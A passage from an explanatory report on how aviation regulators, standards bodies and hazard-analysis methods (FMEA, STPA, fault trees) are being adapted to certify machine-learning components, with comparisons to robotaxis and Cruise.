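| EASA | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third edition of its guidance in June 2026 | Rules for the separate areas of aviation |
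| SAE and EUROCAE (ARP6983/ED-324) | Drafted a joint standard through a committee created in 2019 | Publication, and any guidance for the two strictest assurance levels |

The FAA's trial concerned a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaced a calculation that needed more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function needed only level D, the lowest level with assurance requirements. Collins documented the training data, the conditions of use and the test results, and the FAA approved this approach as a means of compliance. The trial shows that a learned function can get through the existing process, but it provides little evidence about a learned function that moves a control surface.

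*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a wider US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uses such as flight control and collision avoidance as promising, but reports uncertainty about how to certify them confidently.

EASA says its November 2025 proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and aims for a framework that other areas of aviation could later use. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area.

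The joint standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D. EASA has also said that it will initially accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. This limit is sensible while evidence is scarce, but it depends on engineers rating the severity of malfunctions correctly. Boeing gave MCAS a "major" rating, which calls for level C. If engineers underrate a malfunction of a machine-learning component in the same way, the limit will not exclude that component.

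### Hazard analysis of learned systems

Researchers have adapted both FMEA and STPA to machine learning, with different results for the analyst.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that lists the ways an AI system can fail, with their causes, warning signs and controls. Besides broken parts, the causes include wrongly labelled training data, changes in the documents a system searches, software tools that time out, and people who trust the output too readily. For systems in which several AI programs work together, the list also includes communication failures and behaviour that emerges only when the programs interact.

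This broad use of "failure" includes many problems that a conventional FMEA of components would leave out, but some entries are very general. An analyst can write that conditions in service may differ from those in the training data without knowing which conditions will cause a dangerous output. Such an entry shows the need for monitoring and tests but cannot replace them.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies the method to the most advanced AI models. It argues that developers cannot be highly confident they have found every significant risk unless they search for hazards systematically.

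*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses STPA for software with machine-learning components. In one example, the hazard is that the system produces faulty information, and the constraint is that it must avoid doing so or warn the user. Developers might add a check that blocks bad answers, but the paper also lists blocking correct answers as an unsafe control action, so the check needs its own analysis. The paper proposes using language models to support this work.

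*RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the usual steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but that analysts must reinterpret them for a control policy trained by reinforcement learning. One reason is that STPA requires analysts to work out why a controller might issue an unsafe command. They can look for an answer in the logic of conventional software, but a trained policy may offer only examples of its behavior, so they need experiments as well as a diagram.

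STPA can still produce useful requirements without explaining how a model works internally. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, a study of a robot that assists with breast X-rays, describes turning possible causes of unsafe commands into testable measures such as time limits and confirmation steps. Koopman's advice that a robotaxi should wait for remote assistance after a collision is a requirement of this kind.

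Fault trees are harder to adapt, and published examples for learned functions are scarce. Engineers can draw the tree, but they also need a probability for the box marked "model gives a wrong output". Suppose a model misjudges 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes and 1 in 10 unusual ones. If 1% of scenes are unusual, its overall error rate is about 1 in 500:

99% × 1/1,000 + 1% × 1/10 ≈ 1 in 500

If the car moves to a district where 10% of scenes are unusual, the rate rises to about 1 in 92, although the model has not changed. These figures are invented, but they show why a rate measured in one place may be wrong in another. Two models trained on similar data may also fail on the same scenes, so multiplying their error rates at an AND gate could badly understate the chance that both fail together.

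### Where the comparison stops

The MAX case is most informative about functions that, like MCAS, have a few known inputs and a defined job. A robotaxi's cameras and lidars can record such varied scenes that no list of situations will be complete. Manufacturers therefore need to search for known hazards and also to detect unfamiliar conditions and limit the harm from them.

Long service records also help less when the software changes every few weeks. By the same statistics as for aircraft, showing that a type of collision happens less than once in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one, and much of that mileage would come from earlier versions of the software. Manufacturers can count some of this earlier mileage if they show that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but this is difficult for a learned function whose behaviour nobody can trace to particular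 weights.

Outside aviation, often no authority certifies a design before it is used. California had given Cruise permits to run cars without safety drivers and to charge for rides, and it suspended the driverless permit three weeks after the crash. After receiving reports of crashes, NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. For most other AI systems, including general-purpose models, no regulator has the FAA's power to withhold approval until it accepts a safety assessment, and the developer largely decides how thorough the assessment is.
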